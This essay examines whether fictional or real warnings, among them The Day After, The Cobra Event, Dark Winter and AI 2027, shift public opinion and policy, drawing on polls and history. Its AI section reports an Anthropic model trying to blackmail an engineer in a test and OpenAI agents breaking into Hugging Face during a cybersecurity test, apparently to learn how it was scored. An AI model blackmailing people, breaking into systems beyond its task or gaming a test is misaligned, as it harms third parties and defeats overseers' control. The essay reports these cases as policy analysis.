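Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, thought reports of the polls had focused too much on policy. They surveyed households two weeks before the film and again afterwards, and found substantial changes in how likely people thought a nuclear war was and whether they expected, or even wanted, to survive one. People felt less able to help prevent a war but were more likely to say they would try.

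This conflicts with Fiske's summary on likelihood but fits Carroll's experiments, in which imagining an event made it seem more likely. But many of the changes also appeared in people who hadn't watched the film. Schofield and Pavelchak attributed this to the publicity. Other news could also have contributed, since Soviet negotiators walked out of arms talks three days after the broadcast.

Overpeck describes two families whom a television news programme interviewed about the film. The family that supported nuclear deterrence called it propaganda, and the family that supported a nuclear freeze called it a slap in the face for the complacent. The families agreed on what the film's message was, but neither changed its mind.

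### What the film did to Reagan

A film that doesn't change the public's policy views could still matter if it changes a president's mind. Reagan watched a tape of *The Day After* on 10 October, six weeks before the broadcast. In *Diary Entry*, Reagan (1983) called it very effective and wrote that it "left me greatly depressed". He concluded that the United States had to do all it could to have a deterrent and prevent nuclear war, which was already his position before he saw the film.

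Historians disagree about the film's effect on policy. David Craig, a television producer and professor, argues in his book *Apocalypse Television* that it helped end the Cold War. He told GBH's *Forty years after The Day After* (2023) that a fictional film could reach more people than news programmes about the arms race. Intondi (2024) reviews the book in *The Power of Movies, Then and Now* and largely agrees. He thinks the film, the freeze movement and a huge rally in New York in 1982 helped persuade Reagan to sign a treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 1987. Overpeck, by contrast, found no immediately noticeable effect on foreign policy. Reagan still insisted on putting new missiles in Europe and sped up research into missile defence.

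The Hoover Institution's *Reagan's Plan* summarises the scholar Beth Fischer's argument that the administration reversed its Soviet policy in ten weeks, between a hostile speech by a senior official on 31 October 1983 and a much friendlier address by Reagan on 16 January 1984. The film was broadcast between those dates, but Reagan had already seen it three weeks before the hostile speech, so the timing of the broadcast is weak evidence that the film caused the change.

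There were many other causes. The Soviet air force shot down a Korean airliner in September 1983. In early November, the Soviet military came close to mistaking a NATO exercise for a nuclear first strike. On 18 November, according to his diary, Reagan attended a "most sobering" briefing on the American plan for nuclear war. He had asked for that plan in October 1981.

The same diary entry contains a better clue to why the policy changed. Reagan and Shultz had discussed opening new channels to the Soviet leaders. The reason he gave was that the Soviets were so afraid of an attack that somebody ought to tell them nobody was planning one. He mentioned the film only as "anti-nuke" propaganda, and added that "we're going to take it over".

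The film may have made the briefing and the near miss affect him more deeply. But there is little evidence that it was a turning point, and the treaty came four years later, after Mikhail Gorbachev had become the Soviet leader. Intondi also counts the fact that we are all still alive as a sign of the film's success, but supporters of deterrence could say the same about their policy.

### Ukraine and Covid-19

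On 21–23 January 2022, a month before Russia invaded Ukraine, YouGov asked Britons about the likely causes of human extinction. When it asked again after the invasion, the share naming nuclear war had risen from 43% to 61%. The shares naming other causes hardly changed (climate change went from 42% to 41%), so general pessimism doesn't explain the rise. Support for government contingency plans rose by eight points for nuclear war, with no comparable rise for any other threat.

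This is about as good as polling evidence gets without an experiment, because the wording stayed the same, the polls were close together, and only the answer that the invasion should have affected changed. In 2023 the figure was still 55%, so two-thirds of the rise remained, whereas the extra attention that followed *The Day After* faded within weeks.

The invasion made a nuclear attack seem closer, but nobody had used a nuclear weapon, and Britons learned about the danger partly from commentators describing what President Vladimir Putin might do. Their concern therefore came from both a real event and stories about what might follow.

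Covid-19 killed millions of people and disrupted nearly everyone's life, but it barely changed the share of Britons who named a pandemic as a likely cause of extinction. YouGov also asked whether the pandemic had changed people's confidence that humanity would survive. Almost half said it hadn't, 25% were less confident and 19% were more confident. YouGov suggests the speed of vaccination may have encouraged some of the 19%.

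The comparison with Ukraine is a little unfair, because YouGov asked soon after the invasion but almost two years into the pandemic. Fear of extinction by disease may have jumped in the spring of 2020 and then faded. But Covid-19 also showed people that a pandemic can end with most of them alive, while the invasion made nuclear war look more likely without showing how one would end. A real disaster therefore won't necessarily make people more worried about extinction.

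### A novel, an exercise and the anthrax letters

In Richard Preston's novel *The Cobra Event*, published in October 1997, a scientist releases an engineered virus in New York. President Bill Clinton read it and began asking people what they thought. Liptak's *Pathogen induced collapse* retells a story from the book *Germs* in which Clinton took the deputy defense secretary, John Hamre, into the Oval Office to ask whether the plot was plausible.

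On 10 April 1998 Clinton met scientists and senior advisers to discuss biological weapons. His press secretary said he had wanted a thorough briefing, according to USIS Washington File's *Clinton Leads Discussion of Genetics & Biological Weapons* (1998). The scholar Martha Crenshaw, quoted in TIME, wrote that he held the meeting because he had read the novel. On 21 October he signed a budget with about $51 million for a national stockpile of medicines and vaccines.

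No other story described here has such a direct link to a policy, but Clinton said that real attacks had influenced him too, including the 1993 World Trade Center bombing and the 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway. He also mentioned the bombings of American embassies in Africa, but those happened in August 1998, too late to explain a meeting in April. Preston had consulted more than a hundred experts, some of them officials in Clinton's own administration, so the novel partly reflected concerns that the president's staff already had.

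Virologists found the plot implausible. In MIT Technology Review's *Science-Fiction Policy* (1998), C. J. Peters of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) said there was "no way in hell" the virus would work. The article objected to the administration's request for $300 million for stockpiles, vaccine research and training, when tuberculosis and malaria had killed nearly six million people the year before. It also pointed out that the cult Aum Shinrikyo had attempted at least nine biological attacks in the early 1990s, all of which failed without anyone noticing. The invented attack had therefore got more of the president's attention than nine real ones, even though experts considered it impossible.

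Preston's story persuaded Clinton without being mechanistically plausible, so a scenario's success with politicians shouldn't be treated as a sign of its quality. The stockpile could still be a good idea, because medicines can be useful in many kinds of emergency, not just an outbreak of Preston's virus.

Hamre later moved to a think tank and had the idea for the Dark Winter exercise, according to the Center for Health Security's *Dark Winter*. On 22 and 23 June 2001, former senior officials played the National Security Council during a fictional smallpox attack, with former senator Sam Nunn as the president. They had 12 million doses of vaccine for 280 million people. When they asked how the outbreak would develop, one of the organisers estimated three million infections and a million deaths, with no end in sight.

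Nunn told Congress about the exercise a month later. But according to Pitt Med, the magazine of the University of Pittsburgh's medical school, relatively few people heard about it at first, and most of those who did weren't very alarmed. After the attacks of 11 September, Vice President Dick Cheney watched the tapes and asked for a briefing, and the government ordered new vaccine within the week.

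The magazine got much of its account from the organisers, who had just moved to Pittsburgh and were proud of the exercise. Cheney's chief of staff, Lewis Libby, remembered it differently. "It's a dramatic briefing," he said, "but we were well on this road already" (*Washington Post*, quoted in Scahill, *Germ Boys and Yes Men*). In 1996, Libby had published a novel about a smallpox epidemic, so he probably needed little persuading.

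Spending on biodefence rose sharply after the real attacks. The stockpile had received about $50 million a year since 1999. In 2002, after somebody had killed five people by posting anthrax to journalists and senators, it got $644 million, nearly 13 times as much, according to Government Executive's *Efforts to prevent bioterror attacks intensify* (2002). That June, President George W. Bush signed a bill that provided $4.6 billion for defences against bioterrorism, including $640 million for smallpox vaccine, although nobody had attacked the country with smallpox. The attacks probably determined how much the government spent, and Dark Winter and similar warnings probably affected what it bought. The anthrax letters followed 11 September by only a few weeks, so their effects can't be measured separately.

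### AI 2027 in Washington

Vice President JD Vance said in May 2025, a month after *AI 2027* appeared, that he had read it. He told the columnist Ross Douthat, who had interviewed Kokotajlo on his podcast, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on". Rodriguez and Cox say that millions of people have read the scenario.

It's harder to say what Vance took from AI 2027. *SE Gyges' response to AI 2027* cites the interview to argue that readers have generally taken the scenario as a warning about competition with China, not about unsafe AI. Other readers were more encouraged, because Vance had treated a pause as at least conceivable. Both readings are possible. In the story, the committee keeps using an AI it distrusts because it fears China, and a reader who already sees China as the main problem could easily conclude that America should go faster. No policy in the following months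 can be traced to his reading of the scenario.

A congressional hearing in June 2025 also mixed fiction with real-world concerns. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi played a clip that he said came from *The Matrix*, described it as a "rogue AI army" that had escaped human control, and called the nightmare scenario a wake-up call (U.S. Congress, 2025). In between, he warned that China was making an all-out push to dominate human-level AI. He also said he was working on a bill, the AGI Safety Act, to require human-level AI to be aligned with human values.

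*Congress Asks Better Questions* reports that Representative Neal Dunn raised actual test results at the same hearing, including a test in which an Anthropic model tried to blackmail an engineer. Anthropic's head of policy told him that safety testing might help, and Dunn replied that he wasn't sure he felt a lot better. Lawmakers were evidently willing to use fiction and evidence together, so it is hard to credit either one for any bill that followed.

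### From a break-in to a resignation

Some members of Congress were worried well before the events of 2026. In April that year Representative Maxwell Frost said he had no faith that Congress would set sensible limits, and imagined that in ten years "the house is on fire" (Newsday).

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR reported in August that about 700 agents had joined in, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored. This was a real case of AI systems doing something harmful that nobody had asked for, though it was nothing like a takeover, since people regained control.

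The biggest surge of attention came two months later, after a resignation. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) gives most of these dates:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face |
| 3 September | Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announce a bill to ban superintelligence |
| 8 September | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic |
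| 9 September | Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, puts the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10% |
| 12 September | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for slower gains in AI capability |
| 13–15 September | Pollsters question Americans for Politico |
| 23 September | Sanders and Casar formally unveil their bill |

Coxon accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* calls him a low-level employee who had been at Anthropic for four months, and reports that his warning got 142 million views on X alone. Amodei and others had said similar things to Axios for years, and Axios thinks the tone and timing of Coxon's warning made the difference. The warning may also have been harder to dismiss as marketing because Coxon had given up his job and Hubinger, who kept his, had publicly agreed with him.

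The statements that spread most widely described how great the danger could be but not how a catastrophe would unfold. Axios almost immediately published a list of ways AI could kill everyone, divided into people using AI as a weapon and people losing control of it. That Saturday, Coxon told the BBC that disaster could come in two years in the worst case, or in six months to a year in a scenario involving swarms of autonomous agents. Within a week, press coverage of the resignation had produced several short scenarios, some of which resembled what had happened in July.

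Politicians reacted quickly too. Representative Ted Lieu renewed his push for an AI "kill switch", Sanders invited senators to a briefing, and Senator Ted Cruz, who usually stresses the race with China, called the risks "dangerous and frightening". Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed Amodei's call to slow down. In November, Amodei outlined legislation that included outside testing and government power to block risky training. President Donald Trump said he had no concerns about extinction and was more worried about losing the AI race.

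Sanders and Casar announced their ban five days before Coxon resigned, so the resignation can't have caused it. The resignation did give the ban's formal launch a much bigger audience. The break-in could have contributed, since Axios describes Washington as already rattled by it, but Sanders had proposed limits on AI before, and Lieu's kill switch was also an old idea. The resignation is a more plausible cause of the senators' briefing and of Amodei's essay, which appeared four days later.

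The most direct consequence of the break-in is a lawsuit that California filed against OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of poor safeguards. The court can examine the attack in a way that it couldn't examine a forecast of one.

### What the polls can show about September

No published poll seems to have asked Americans the same question about extinction shortly before the break-in, between the break-in and the resignation, and after the resignation. SmarterArticles compares a YouGov survey from October 2025, in which 53% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity, with the Politico poll, in which 63% saw at least a moderate risk that it would, and concludes that belief "rose on cue". Belief may have risen, but someone can see a moderate risk of something without thinking it likely, so the ten-point difference could come entirely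 from the wording.

YouGov asked the same question about AI in repeated British surveys, and the share of respondents naming it as a likely cause of extinction more than doubled between January 2022 and 2023. But ChatGPT, which people could try for themselves, and many alarming headlines both appeared in that period, so the figures can't separate their effects.

A longer American survey series has the same weakness. The share of Americans who told the Pew Research Center they were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% by mid-2026, according to SmarterArticles. That question isn't about extinction, and the latest figure is too early to show any change in September.

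SmarterArticles also argues that the September warnings changed what people believed but not what they did. However, two pieces of its evidence are from before September, so they can't show how people responded. The most striking evidence it gives is that only about 300 people joined the largest protest yet held specifically about AI safety, a London march in February, more than six months before Coxon resigned. It also cites a Gallup survey from March, which didn't include AI among 16 national worries.

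Hundreds of thousands of people marched against nuclear weapons in New York in June 1982, more than a year before *The Day After* aired. By the time the film came out, the movement already had members, organisers and a simple demand. The AI warnings of 2026 reached an enormous audience, but the existing movement against AI risk was tiny.

### Whether a vivid warning has to be real

Many people who worry about AI assume that governments won't act until AI causes a disaster like Chernobyl. Others think a warning has to be vivid but can be fictional, and they put their hopes in detailed scenarios, films and video games.

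*The Cobra Event* is the best example of a story doing more than real events to raise concern. Its virus was implausible, yet the novel helped start a programme that still exists. Aum Shinrikyo's unnoticed attacks also support the view that stories do more, since a real event can't worry people who never hear about it. The best counterexample is *The Day After*. It would be hard to make a more vivid warning or show it to more people, but it didn't change viewers' policy preferences. Dark Winter was also vivid, but it had little influence until real attacks made officials want to hear about it.

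The audience probably explains part of the difference. Clinton could order a briefing the day after finishing a novel, and a stockpile was a cheap, specific request. Most viewers of *The Day After* could only vote or join a campaign. Fiske found that anti-nuclear activists differed from everyone else mainly in thinking often about nuclear war and believing that citizens could help prevent it. A frightening film can make people think about nuclear war, but those in Schofield and Pavelchak's survey came away feeling less able to do anything about it.

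These examples also make stories look more powerful than they are, because people remember the ones that affected policy. Clinton must have read many thrillers that led to no new programmes, and nobody has counted the government exercises that participants soon forgot.

Real events provide evidence, which a story can't do however vivid it is. The sceptical forecasters of 2023 said that demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their minds. But a story can prepare people to recognise an event when it happens. Someone who had read about an AI company losing control of its agents might have seen the July break-in as more than a badly secured test. If that interpretation was wrong, the story would have misled them.

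Governments have also taken an extreme danger seriously without a disaster or a film to prompt them. Physicists convinced American leaders that an atomic bomb was possible years before anyone had exploded one. But the physicists also warned that Germany might build one first, and the government responded by building its own. Vance's worry about what China would do during an AI pause is similar.
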